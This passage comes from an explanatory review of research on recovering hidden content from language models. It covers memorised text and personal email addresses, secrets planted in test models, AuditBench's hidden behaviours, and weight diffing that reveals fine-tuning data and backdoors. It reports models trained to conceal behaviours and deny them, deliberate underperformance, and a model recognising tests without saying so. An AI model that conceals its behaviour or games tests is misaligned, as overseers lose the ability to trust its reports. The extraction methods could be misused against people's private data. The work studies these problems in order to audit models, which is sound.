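The test also rejects near-perfect copies. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) allows continuations to differ from the original by up to five token insertions, deletions or substitutions. Adding up the probabilities of all these variants is impossible, because there are more than a trillion ways to change just two tokens out of 50. Estimating the total reliably by sampling can take about 100,000 attempts per passage. The paper instead uses beam search to find the most likely variants and adds up their exact probabilities, which gives a minimum for the true total and takes about as much computation as 20 samples.

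Llama 2 70B had memorised 1,606 passages of *The Great Gatsby* that the word-for-word test missed, including 1,289 that scored exactly zero on it. In one case, a version with an extra space after a dash had a probability of 78%. For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, the share of extractable passages rose from 1.42% under the word-for-word test to 2.57% under the looser test. The gap between the two tests grew with model size, so the word-for-word figures may understate memorisation most in the largest models.

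### Personal data

Personal details are much shorter than the passages in these book tests, so a lucky guess is harder to rule out. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes a test of GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model whose training data included emails from the energy company Enron. The researchers prompted the model 5,000 times with an email header that had the sender, recipient and subject left blank. On average over three such runs, the replies contained 374 different addresses that appear in the Enron emails.

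The researchers could count those addresses only because they had the training data. A model prompted with "please send an email to" will nearly always write something that looks like an address, whether or not the address exists. Most holders of the weights can't check against the training data, so they would need some other way to tell real addresses from invented ones.

Token probabilities help the holder check whether a model has memorised a text they already have. While checking the code for their books study, Cooper and colleagues ran 10,000 Enron passages through Pythia 1B in two and a half minutes. The model's most probable continuation matched the original text exactly for 0.74% of them. Counting every passage with a probability above zero gave 5.52%, which the researchers treat as a loose upper limit because it includes text the model may have produced by generalising.

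Companies often fine-tune models on their own records, and it is hard to predict which details a model will retain. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), the number of times a detail appeared in the training data explained less than 24% of the variation in whether the researchers could extract it. Extraction rates also varied across seven languages, even for models trained on the same data. Removing duplicates is therefore unlikely to protect a customer whose details appear only once.

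There is less evidence on what reading the weights or activations would add. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) uses only black-box methods and leaves white-box extraction to future work. The Enron prompts also relied only on the model's output, so they can't show whether a probe or an SAE would have found more addresses.

### Where the memorised text is

Interpretability has made more progress on finding where a known passage is stored. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) traces how training affected memorised passages in Pythia-1B. The influences behind memorisation were spread across the model, with distinct peaks in some regions. Throughout training, the memorised passages were most sensitive to changes in the lower layers. This kind of analysis follows a model through training, but someone who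 holds the weights usually has only the final version.

*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) narrows the search for where to edit a trained model to at most five layers. Its method starts with a prompt and its memorised continuation, and picks the first token of the continuation that isn't punctuation, a single letter or a very common word. It then converts the output of each layer's MLP (the part that processes each token's activations separately) into scores for every token in the vocabulary, much as the logit lens does. It uses these scores to choose which layers to edit. Changing a few layers may be enough to disrupt a passage that depends on many, so this doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that memorisation is spread out.

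Vigouroux and Sharkey took the same idea further by removing memorised sequences from a 12-block model. In all this work, the researchers knew which text they were looking for. The methods may help a developer delete a passage, but they don't let someone who holds the weights list the unknown texts stored in them.

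## Experiments that plant a secret in a model and try to recover it

When a tool for reading activations suggests that a model is concealing something, researchers usually have nothing to check the suggestion against, whereas they can check an extracted page of *The Great Gatsby* against the book. They therefore build test models by training in a secret, either a piece of information or a habit, along with a tendency to deny it. Because they know the secret, they can count how often each method recovers it and compare reading the model's activations with questioning the model.

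### Three kinds of secret

Several research groups have used the test models that Cywiński and colleagues built, which come in three kinds:

- The secret-word model, based on Gemma 2 9B, hints at a word such as "gold" without saying it. The word never appears in the training conversations, so the model has to infer it from the hints.
- A model based on Llama 3.3 70B receives an ordinary question together with a hidden instruction, such as to answer in the form of a telegram. The instruction is in Base64, a standard code that looks like a string of random letters and digits. The model follows the instruction but won't reveal it.
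- Another model based on Gemma 2 9B gives advice suited to a woman (or, in a different copy, to a man). If users ask what gender it takes them to be, it replies that it can't tell.

Planting a secret can be cheap. Training the secret-word model took about ten and a half minutes on one data-centre chip.

To score a recovery method, Cywiński and colleagues had a small language model, the auditor, guess the secret from the method's output, one question and the test model's reply. The auditor got one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction, and the researchers counted the closest of the five. Random guessing gets the gender right half the time, so a 60% success rate would be poor for the gender but excellent for the word.

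As a check, the researchers ran the same white-box tools on the original models, which had no planted secret. The output helped the auditor only with the hidden instruction, because the original Llama model could already decode some Base64. So the tools were mostly picking up what the researchers had planted. But the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for, and many people who hold a model's weights would not.

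### Asking compared with reading

The most effective black-box methods had the model complete a half-written text. In one, the researchers wrote the opening of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:". In another, they started the user's next message and had the model finish it, on the theory that secrecy training mainly affects the model's own replies. These methods recovered the hidden instruction and the gender more than 90% of the time.

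The wording of the opening could matter a lot. On a separate set of test questions, each of ten openings recovered the gender between 45% and 88% of the time. All ten openings for the hidden instruction worked at least 98% of the time. For the secret word, nine openings never worked and the tenth worked 5% of the time. Training had strongly suppressed the English word, and asking for it in another language helped.

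In the first version of the study, the logit lens and SAEs were best at recovering the secret word. Both worked better when the user asked for a hint than when the user demanded the word. A model can refuse to reveal the word without using it in its calculations.

One reader suggested getting around this by asking the model for a word unrelated to the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues replied that they expected such prompts to make the model recall its secret, but that building them into the direct questions would unfairly favour white-box tools. That is a good reason to leave them out when comparing methods, but someone who holds the weights and wants the secret can use any prompt that works.

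In the latest version of their study, Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that their original training made white-box methods unrealistically strong on the secret-word models. All 450 training examples were about the guessing game, and fine-tuning on such narrow data can leave patterns in the activations that are unusually easy to read. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes revised models, which cover 20 secret words instead of three and were trained on data that was 90% ordinary chat. On these models, the best of the original white-box methods found the word only 4% of the time. The tools and the type of secret were the same, so results from one set of planted secrets may depend heavily on how the researchers planted them.

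### Activation oracles

The logit lens produces a list of tokens and an SAE produces a list of features, and someone still has to interpret the list. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. Karvonen and colleagues make the oracle from a copy of the model they want to study, and use it in four steps:

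1. Run the target model on a prompt, such as a demand for the secret word, and save the activations from a middle layer.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer number, one placeholder for each saved activation vector, and a question such as "What is the secret word in this text?"
3. Run the oracle and, after its second layer, add each saved vector to the oracle's own activations at the matching placeholder.
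4. Let the oracle write its answer.

The addition in the third step follows the formula

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖,

where *h* is the oracle's activation vector at the placeholder and *v* is the saved one. Dividing by ‖*v*‖ and multiplying by ‖*h*‖ gives the saved vector the same length as the oracle's own, so that neither swamps the other.

The oracle learns from about a million examples. In 600,000 of them, it predicts the words just before or after the passage that the activations came from. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. The remaining 64,000 are questions about instructions the target model was following, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, took ten hours on one H100 chip. All the training activations came from the original model, not from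 a model with a planted secret.

On the revised test models, the oracle found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. It scored 59% on the hidden instruction, compared with 52%. The oracle matched or beat the best black-box method on the word and the gender, but having the model complete a half-written message worked better than the oracle on the instruction.

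A success rate of 21% also means that the oracle was wrong about four times in five. It wasn't trained to express uncertainty, so it often gives an answer when it has little evidence. Someone who holds the weights but doesn't know the secret can't easily tell which answers are correct.

The oracle can't have found the secret word by reconstructing the prompt, the weakness that Barez and colleagues warned of, because the word wasn't in the prompt. Its recovery of the hidden instruction is weaker evidence, because the prompt contains the instruction in Base64, and an oracle that recovered the string might decode it. A holder who noticed the string could read it with any Base64 decoder, but Cywiński and colleagues deliberately chose an auditor for this test that couldn't decode Base64.

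Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether the oracle could recover facts that were only in the weights. They invented 100 people, gave each of them six characteristics, such as a favourite food, and fine-tuned models on 500 biographies and interviews for each person. They then entered only "My name is" and a name, and asked the oracle about the person. For the open-weight models, the oracle answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with 5% for an untrained copy of the model. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it answered 35% correctly. So the oracle could read some information that the prompt didn't contain. But the fine-tuned open-weight models answered more than 80% of such questions correctly when the researchers asked them directly.

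Because an oracle is itself a capable language model, it can also draw conclusions that the target model didn't. If the activations record that a user mentioned rupees and the monsoon, the oracle might answer that the user lives in India even though the target model never inferred this. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes ways to improve the method, including better training conversations and using activations from several layers at once, but predicts that the biggest gains will come from a better main training task.

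### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle needs a question, so its user must have some idea of what to look for. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation vector without being asked a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build an NLA from two copies of the target model, a verbaliser and a reconstructor. The verbaliser turns an activation vector *h* into a few short paragraphs of text, *z*. The reconstructor receives only this text and produces an estimate of the vector, *ĥ*. Training reduces the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², the same error that an SAE minimises, but an NLA represents the vector as English text instead of a list of features.

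A verbaliser that has not been trained on inputs containing activation vectors produces nonsense, so the researchers first train both copies on summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 summarises many text fragments. The verbaliser learns to produce each summary from the activations at the end of the fragment, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. The verbaliser then writes several descriptions of each vector, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to produce the kind that led to accurate reconstructions. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions.

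The researchers measure accuracy as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average error of the NLA) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation).

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. The head start alone gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on a harder kind of secret. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. An automated auditor identified the motivation in 12 to 15% of attempts when it had a natural language autoencoder. Without one, it succeeded in under 3% of attempts, even with other interpretability tools.

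In earlier versions of this game, interpretability tools helped auditors by leading them to the training data behind the behaviour. The auditors with NLAs sometimes succeeded without that data, which makes the result more relevant to most people who hold a model's weights, since they don't have it either. But these auditors failed more than four times out of five, and Anthropic calls the game a toy model.

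An NLA can be better at recovering the secret word if the holder also has the original model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies an NLA to the difference between the activations of a secret-word model and those of the original model. This recovered the word for most of the models, and training the NLA further on such differences improved its results on models it hadn't seen. The method was less successful at detecting a more general tendency to misbehave. On that task it beat a black-box baseline but not the best methods for comparing models.

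An NLA's verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens for every vector it describes, so reading a whole conversation this way takes far more computing than producing the conversation did.

### Whether the descriptions are true

Training an NLA rewards descriptions that allow the reconstructor to rebuild the activations, whether or not the descriptions are true. In principle, the verbaliser and reconstructor could develop a private code in which, for example, text about baking stands for dogs. The reconstruction would be accurate, but the fluent English would mislead readers about what the activations represent.

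*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that this can happen. It counts a statement as plausible if it fits the passage, so saying that a passage about greyhounds is about dogs would be plausible. The researchers started training an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on deliberately bad guesses. After full training, it rebuilt activations almost as accurately as a normal NLA, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Even with a normal start, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during training.

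*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also found private codes, in an artificial setting where the researchers knew exactly what the activations contained. Two obvious changes to the NLA's training failed to prevent them. Training the target model to make its activations easier to decode did work. That could suit a developer, but it doesn't help someone who wants to read an existing model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes in their own NLAs, trained on Claude models. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled the bullet points and translated the text into French, and found that reconstruction became only slightly less accurate. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording or order, but weaker evidence against a code in which one topic stands for another, because the French word for "baking" could stand for dogs just as well as the English word.

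Their editing experiments are a better answer. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. With a strong enough addition, "mouse" and "house" replaced "rabbit" as the most common endings, though this worked only about half the time.

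In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the prompt also contained a scoring rule that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and altering the activations to match, produced more odd numbers than a random change did. This probably would not have worked if the word "reward" had been a code for something unrelated. These are only a few examples, though, and neither experiment involved a planted secret.

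Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that many details in the descriptions are false. For example, the NLA's description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to determine whether a particular claim was true.

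The researchers measured all of these error rates on claims about the input text, which they could check. A holder can't do the same for a claim about something the model is concealing, and has no reason to assume that such a claim is equally reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the descriptions mainly to suggest hypotheses, which they then test by other methods.

### Amplified reasoning

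A method that researchers presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026 needs no description of the activations, because the secret appears in the model's own output. It uses two versions of a model, an ordinary one with weights *θ*_M and one with weights *θ*_R that has had further training to reason at length before it answers. The method takes the change that this training made and exaggerates it:

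*θ*(*α*) = *θ*_M + *α*(*θ*_R − *θ*_M).

Setting *α* to 1 gives the normal reasoning model, and setting it to 2 doubles the change. The researchers expected that a model that reasons for longer and keeps reconsidering would be less able to avoid the secret. If *α* is too high, the output breaks down into repetition, so the best variants amplify some layers more than others.

They tested this on Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion weights, using their own versions of Cywiński and colleagues' three secrets. The 8-billion-weight model revealed the secret word in 3.1% of samples normally and 25.5% at *α* = 2. The 32-billion-weight model never revealed the hidden instruction normally, but revealed it in 18.8% of samples at *α* = 2.5. Random weight changes of the same overall size had no such effect on these two secrets. For the third secret, the user's gender, large random changes worked about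 as well as the amplified reasoning.

Combining amplification with a half-written answer sometimes helped a great deal. When the researchers began the model's reasoning with a remark about checking what it knew, the success rate rose to 53.4% for the instruction and 97.7% for the gender. For the secret word, the combination succeeded 9.4% of the time, which was worse than amplification alone.

In more than half of the cases where the 8-billion-weight model revealed the secret word, the word appeared only in its reasoning, so a black-box tester who sees only final answers would miss it. Some of the reasoning also reads as if the model were partly guessing from associations, as a human player would. In one example, the model considered money, bullion and coins before it arrived at the California Gold Rush.

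Amplified reasoning requires the weights but not an understanding of them. The holder subtracts one version's weights from the other's, scales the difference, uses it to make a new model and reads what that model writes. Amplified reasoning is therefore one of the low-effort methods that interpretability has to beat, at least for holders who have both versions of the model.

### AuditBench

A secret word is a convenient test, but developers are more likely to worry about a model's habits. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter the user in almost every conversation. Others behave oddly only in particular circumstances. One, for example, gives glowing feedback to researchers at Anthropic and ordinary feedback to everyone else.

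There are 56 models because the researchers planted each behaviour in four ways. They first trained the model to have the behaviour, using either example conversations or synthetic documents. They then trained it not to confess, using either example replies or KTO, a technique that learns from replies labelled good or bad. Before this second step, the models trained on documents admitted their behaviour in about 51% of tests and those trained on conversations in about 9%. After KTO, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

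An AI agent then investigated each model. It could always chat with the model and write its system prompt, and in most of the 13 configurations it had an extra tool. At the end it submitted up to ten guesses and succeeded if any described the hidden behaviour, so the scoring was fairly generous. The researchers ran every configuration 16 times on every model.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded about 37% of the time. The best two tools, both black-box, raised this to more than 50%. In each, a helper model wrote many varied prompts, the test model completed them, and the agent read the results. One of the two had the test model write messages as if it were the user. The model that favoured Anthropic researchers produced messages such as "I am a researcher from Anthropic, studying AI systems". When the agent sent these back to the model, the model answered with effusive praise, which revealed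 the behaviour.

Activation oracles were the best white-box tool. For models trained on documents and then on example replies, the oracles beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The biggest gain was for a model that subtly argued against AI regulation, where success rose from 0% to 88%. SAEs could also help with this behaviour. The agent ran 50 general prompts through one such model and saw that the most active features included "AI governance and oversight" and "regulatory frameworks", which gave it topics to ask about next.

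But white-box tools helped mainly with the models that were already easier to audit. The hardest models to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had then been trained with KTO to hide it. An auditor would most want evidence beyond the model's own replies when auditing models like these.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent, by checking whether its output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Some tools passed this test reliably but hardly improved the agent's results. Agents often used a good tool only five or ten times before going back to chatting. They followed false leads and struggled to tell which features in a long list mattered. Sometimes they saw the hidden behaviour and mistook it for an ordinary quirk.

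A tool's success rate when tested alone is therefore weak evidence of what an auditor will find with it. Some of this shortfall comes from the agent, and a more capable agent might get more from the same tools. But it might also ask better questions, which would raise the standard the tools have to beat.

Neither AuditBench nor Cywiński and colleagues' study tests the holder's other obvious option, retraining the model to answer honestly. AuditBench's training against confession cut some models' confession rate from 51% to 2%, and a holder could try to reverse that training without knowing the secret. Until someone compares these methods with retraining, even the oracle's 88% shows only an advantage over conversation. People can also prompt a model to mislead audits like these, which makes its answers a less reliable baseline.

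### Secrets that nobody planted

A planted secret usually comes from one short round of fine-tuning on a single subject, whereas a commercial model goes through several stages of training on far more varied data. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that secrets that arise naturally may be spread more widely across a model's activations and so be harder to read. Karvonen and colleagues say that their results come from controlled settings and may not carry over to realistic models. Adding ordinary chat to the training of the secret-word models made the word much harder to find, which supports this caution.

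Other differences work in the opposite direction. Researchers train their test models to deny the secret, but a model that picked up a trait by accident may never have been trained to deny it, so a user might discover the trait just by asking.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) builds tests around information that models acquire without anyone planting it. One test gives Qwen3-8B English essays by native speakers of nine different languages, to see whether a natural language autoencoder can recover the writer's native language from the activations. The researchers also ask the model for the writer's native language in 32 different ways, to check that it can't or won't state it.

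The most convincing natural case comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. The descriptions led them to suspect faulty training data, and they then found examples where someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

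Nobody had planted this fault, and the NLA helped explain it. However, any user could see the odd behaviour, and it took the training data to confirm the explanation. Someone with only the weights could have reached the same hypothesis but would have had to confirm it some other way.

Some suspected secrets can't be checked against any record. On 26% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, NLA descriptions indicated that Claude had recognised a test, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations on Claude's website. Claude's written answers hardly ever mentioned a test. To check the descriptions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test scenarios to be more realistic. The descriptions then mentioned testing less often, as they should if they are accurate. This makes them credible as an overall measure, but it can't establish whether the description of any single conversation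 is right.

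## Working back from weights to training data

Developers of open-weight models often publish both a base model and a version fine-tuned to hold a conversation. Anyone who downloads both can subtract one set of weights from the other. Nearly everything the base model learned from trillions of tokens is still in the fine-tuned version, so it largely cancels out. The resulting weight difference depends mainly on the fine-tuning data. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) points out that this data may take up less than 1 GB, while a model with a trillion weights takes up 2 TB.

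Fine-tuned weights are much harder to interpret without the base model. *Watch the Weights* tested its method on the fine-tuned weights alone, and the method worked perfectly on some models and hardly better than chance on others. Publishing a base model can therefore expose the training data of models that other people make from it.

A holder might recover the fine-tuning data at four levels of detail:

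- the topic, such as baking
- the mixture, such as 60% recipes and 40% restaurant reviews
- a useful substitute, meaning other text that trains a similar model
- exact records, meaning the original wording or specific details from it.

### Traces in unrelated text

A holder can sometimes find the topic without giving the model any text about it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, do this with a method called the Activation Difference Lens (ADL):

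1. Run both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and save the middle-layer activations for the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the result over all the passages.
3. Convert the average difference into tokens, using the logit lens or a similar tool.
4. Add a multiple of the average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers everyday requests, which exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning taught it.

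The third step produced tokens such as "culinary" for a model trained on false facts about baking cakes. In the fourth step, a model trained on risky financial advice answered a request for a joke by recommending high-growth stocks.

Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. An AI agent that had the ADL results and could put five prompts to the models identified the general subject of the training in 91% of cases. An agent with 50 prompts and no ADL results did so in 39%. The first agent identified specific details in 30% of cases, and the second in 1%.

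The researchers think the trace is a kind of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can reduce its error by always shifting its predictions towards baking. When they replaced this part of the fine-tuned model's activations with the base model's, predictions of the fine-tuning documents got worse, but predictions of ordinary web text got better in two of the three models tested.

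### Whether narrow training exaggerates the traces

As with the secret-word models, training on a single subject may make recovery look easier than it would be for a commercial model. Minder and colleagues tested this by adding web text to 40,000 fine-tuning documents. Adding one web passage for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agents' average grade was no higher than 2 out of 5 for any model, partly because some models learned the false facts less well.

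Ordinary chat training left little or no detectable trace. The researchers also compared some of the narrowly trained models with their versions from before chat training, so that the difference included both kinds of training. The agent identified the narrow topic about as well as in the earlier comparison, which suggests that traces of the narrow training masked those of the chat training.

The objection is largely correct for ADL, but the information may still be there for a better method to find. *Diff Mining* compares the scores that the two models give every possible next token. It takes 1,000 ordinary passages, lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each of the first 30 positions, and finds the tokens that appear most often in those lists. This produced more relevant tokens than ADL at every mixture tested, up to two web passages for each fine-tuning document. Agents that used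 these tokens also got better grades.

The researchers also tried a harder case, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have 52 odd habits and then to hide them. The most boosted tokens pointed to at least a third of the habits. They included "chocolate", which the model adds to recipes, and "Kotlin", a programming language it writes in a peculiar way. One habit affects only answers in Spanish, and tokens for colours revealed it once the reference text was in Spanish or several languages.

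The traces therefore don't come only from training on a single topic. But all 52 habits share a theme, and a mix of two parts web text to one part text about cake is still much narrower than the training data of a commercial chat model. *Diff Mining* also needs only the models' output scores, so its success doesn't show that reading activations works. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) similarly found that a language model looking for differences in behaviour did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders.

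### The main directions of a weight difference

ADL and *Diff Mining* both have to run the two models on some text. A holder can also analyse the weight difference directly. For each layer it contains matrices with millions of entries, and singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites such a matrix as a sum of simpler ones, in order of strength. Here is a small example:

```
5  4       4.5  4.5        0.5  -0.5
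4  5   =   4.5  4.5   +   -0.5   0.5
```

The original matrix turns the input (1, 1) into (9, 9), so it multiplies that direction by 9. It leaves (1, −1) unchanged, which is the same as multiplying it by 1. These multipliers are the singular values, and each matrix on the right acts on one of the two directions. Dropping the weaker matrix leaves 4.5 in every position, which approximates the original fairly well. In most matrices the input and output directions differ, but the decomposition works the same way.

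If a layer receives activations *a*, fine-tuning changes its output by Δ*W* · *a*, where Δ*W* is the change in the layer's weights. The strongest output directions of Δ*W* are therefore good candidates for what the fine-tuning taught. *Watch the Weights* keeps the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices per layer. It measures how closely the model's activations align with each direction during ordinary conversations, and flags any conversation where the alignment falls outside the range seen so far.

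The researchers tested this on models with a backdoor, which drop their safety rules when a prompt contains a secret trigger. In eight of nine groups of models, the method flagged at least 93% of the responses to triggered prompts, with a false alarm rate below 1%. In the ninth it flagged 67%, perhaps because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", also appeared in the ordinary conversations. But the method detects a trigger only when someone uses it, so a holder who doesn't know the trigger can't find it this way.

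To see what it finds in released models, the researchers ran a million conversations through the chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, another language model described what the most extreme conversations had in common. The descriptions mentioned emoji for 26 directions in Qwen, one in OLMo and two in Llama. The researchers then gave the models 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used them in half its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

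OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so the researchers could check their results for OLMo against it. Three of OLMo's directions concerned prompts for the image generator Midjourney, as did about 0.1% of the data. But political content made up roughly 2 to 4% of the data and produced no directions, while mathematics made up 5 to 8% of the data and 1.5% of the directions. The researchers suggest that the mathematical examples may have had little effect on OLMo, which solved only 8.5% of the problems in a standard school-level test. Whether or not that is right, the directions can reveal a topic but not its share of the data.

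*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) found the SVD method much less useful for picking out backdoored models. The method had a 0.46 chance of ranking a backdoored model above a harmless one, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This test differed from the original in that the models had been fine-tuned in different matrices from the ones *Watch the Weights* uses, and the task was to classify whole models rather than conversations.

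A more drastic use of SVD is to keep only the strongest direction in each matrix and then question the resulting model. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* reports that this can preserve a planted behaviour while removing the training that taught the model to deny it. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested the method on the AuditBench models. The method greatly improved results for models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, but hardly helped with those that had learned it from example conversations. Another method, which uses only output probabilities, did just as well and could work without the base model.

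Language models can also read a summary of the weight difference. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a model given a one-page summary found most hidden rules of one type, called redirects, but missed most of the other types.

### Training a model to describe its own changes

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), a method for getting a fine-tuned model to describe its own weight difference. DIT uses LoRA, a less compute-intensive form of fine-tuning that limits the change in each matrix to a few directions. This produces an adapter, a small file of changes that anyone can add to a compatible model.

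Researchers made 4,760 versions of a model, each trained to bring up a different topic only when the prompt began with a secret code. For example, one talked about American basketball when the code started with 432. They used 4,660 of these versions to train a single adapter that makes any such version name its topic, and kept 100 for testing. The adapter did not have the codes, but its answers on Qwen3-4B scored 4.76 out of 5 on average, while asking the models directly scored 1.21.

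In a second test, each version learned from 100 invented news stories based on one headline. A new adapter recovered the gist of the headline, with an average score of 4.22 on the same model.

The adapters did not transfer between tasks. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on the headlines, and the headline adapter scored 1.22 on the topics. Another adapter, trained to report the secret codes, got none of 100 right on any of the five models tested. Goel and colleagues suspect that this task is harder because the adapter would have to work backwards through whatever the model uses to recognise the code.

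In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the method much more general by using a larger model and a wider range of behaviours. They trained one adapter on about 600 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. With it, AuditBench's investigating agent identified the hidden behaviour in 59% of attempts, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best white-box tool. An introspection adapter is extra training that makes a model report on itself, so this is close to the comparison with retraining that AuditBench lacked, and retraining beat reading the activations on this benchmark.

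The adapter gave a less complete account of the model with 52 odd habits. Over 100 questions it revealed 16 of them, compared with two for the model alone, but none of the answers mentioned the aim that connects them. An adapter can also produce false reports. When Shenoy and colleagues applied one to two models trained to underperform deliberately, 33% of the replies reported deliberate underperformance or something like it, but so did 16% of the replies from similar models without that training.

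They also tested whether an adapter can report behaviour that was in the model before the adapter's training examples were made. For two behaviours, the success rate fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. Adapters are therefore better at reporting what later fine-tuning added than what was already in the model.

### Estimating the mixture

None of these methods estimates how much of the training data each subject made up. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) attempts this for fine-tuning data that comes from known categories. The holder needs the weights from before and after fine-tuning, and some labelled examples of each category from the same source as the training data.

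WARP creates 15 intermediate models by blending the base model's weights with the final model's in different proportions, as a stand-in for the training history. At each one, it calculates how each labelled example would move the weights, and how closely that movement points towards the final model. If sports stories consistently move the weights that way and business stories don't, the training data probably contained more sport. A small neural network then uses these scores to estimate the percentage of each category in the training data. WARP trains this network on other copies of the base model that were fine-tuned on known mixtures.

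They tested WARP on BERT and GPT-2-small, two small, fairly old language models, with 40 mixtures of each dataset. The table gives the average error in a category's share, in percentage points. The comparison method uses only how much fine-tuning improved the model's predictions of each labelled example. The last column shows the error from assuming all categories are equally common.

| Dataset | BERT, WARP | BERT, comparison | GPT-2, WARP | GPT-2, comparison | Equal shares |
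|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (3 categories) | 9.2 | 7.4 | 10.6 | 21.4 | 22.0 |
| News (4 categories) | 3.1 | 8.4 | 11.5 | 20.0 | 17.9 |
| Reviews (5 categories) | 2.2 | 6.4 | 12.9 | 9.1 | 14.9 |
| Questions (10 categories) | 4.2 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 5.9 | 6.9 |

WARP was better on average, but the simpler method did better in four of the eight cases. The researchers tuned the simpler method for the best accuracy, so a holder might not do as well with it. An error of 11.5 points is large when the average share is 25%. Without the extra network, WARP's average error on BERT was 8.6 points, worse than the simpler method's 6.3.

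The categories in these tests were labels within one dataset, such as sport and business, or one star and five stars. A developer would more likely want to hide the proportions of code, web text and scientific papers. Huang and colleagues leave large language models, which are trained in several stages on dozens of subjects, to future work.

### Finding a substitute

A competitor may not care what the original data was if other data works as well. Morris and colleagues' method, SELECT, searches a large collection of public text for such data. Like the methods for reconstructing images, it treats the weight difference as roughly a sum of gradients, but it selects real passages instead of generating examples.

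For a classification task, the fine-tuned model first labels every passage. SELECT then calculates the gradient for each one, using only the model's last layer to save computing. It builds up a set of passages *B* whose combined training step points as nearly as possible from the base weights *θ*₀ to the fine-tuned weights *θ*_f. With *g*(*x*) as the step that passage *x* would cause, it tries to maximise

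∑ *g*(*x*) · (*θ*_f − *θ*₀), summed over the passages *x* in *B*.

Choosing the passages with the highest individual scores works badly because they tend to be near-duplicates. SELECT therefore adds passages one at a time, taking into account those it has already chosen. It also repeats the calculation at several points between the two sets of weights.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 examples from each of three datasets. They then used SELECT to choose 1,000 Wikipedia passages from a pool of 10,000 and trained a new model on those 1,000.

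| Task | Random passages | SELECT | Original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopedia categories | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

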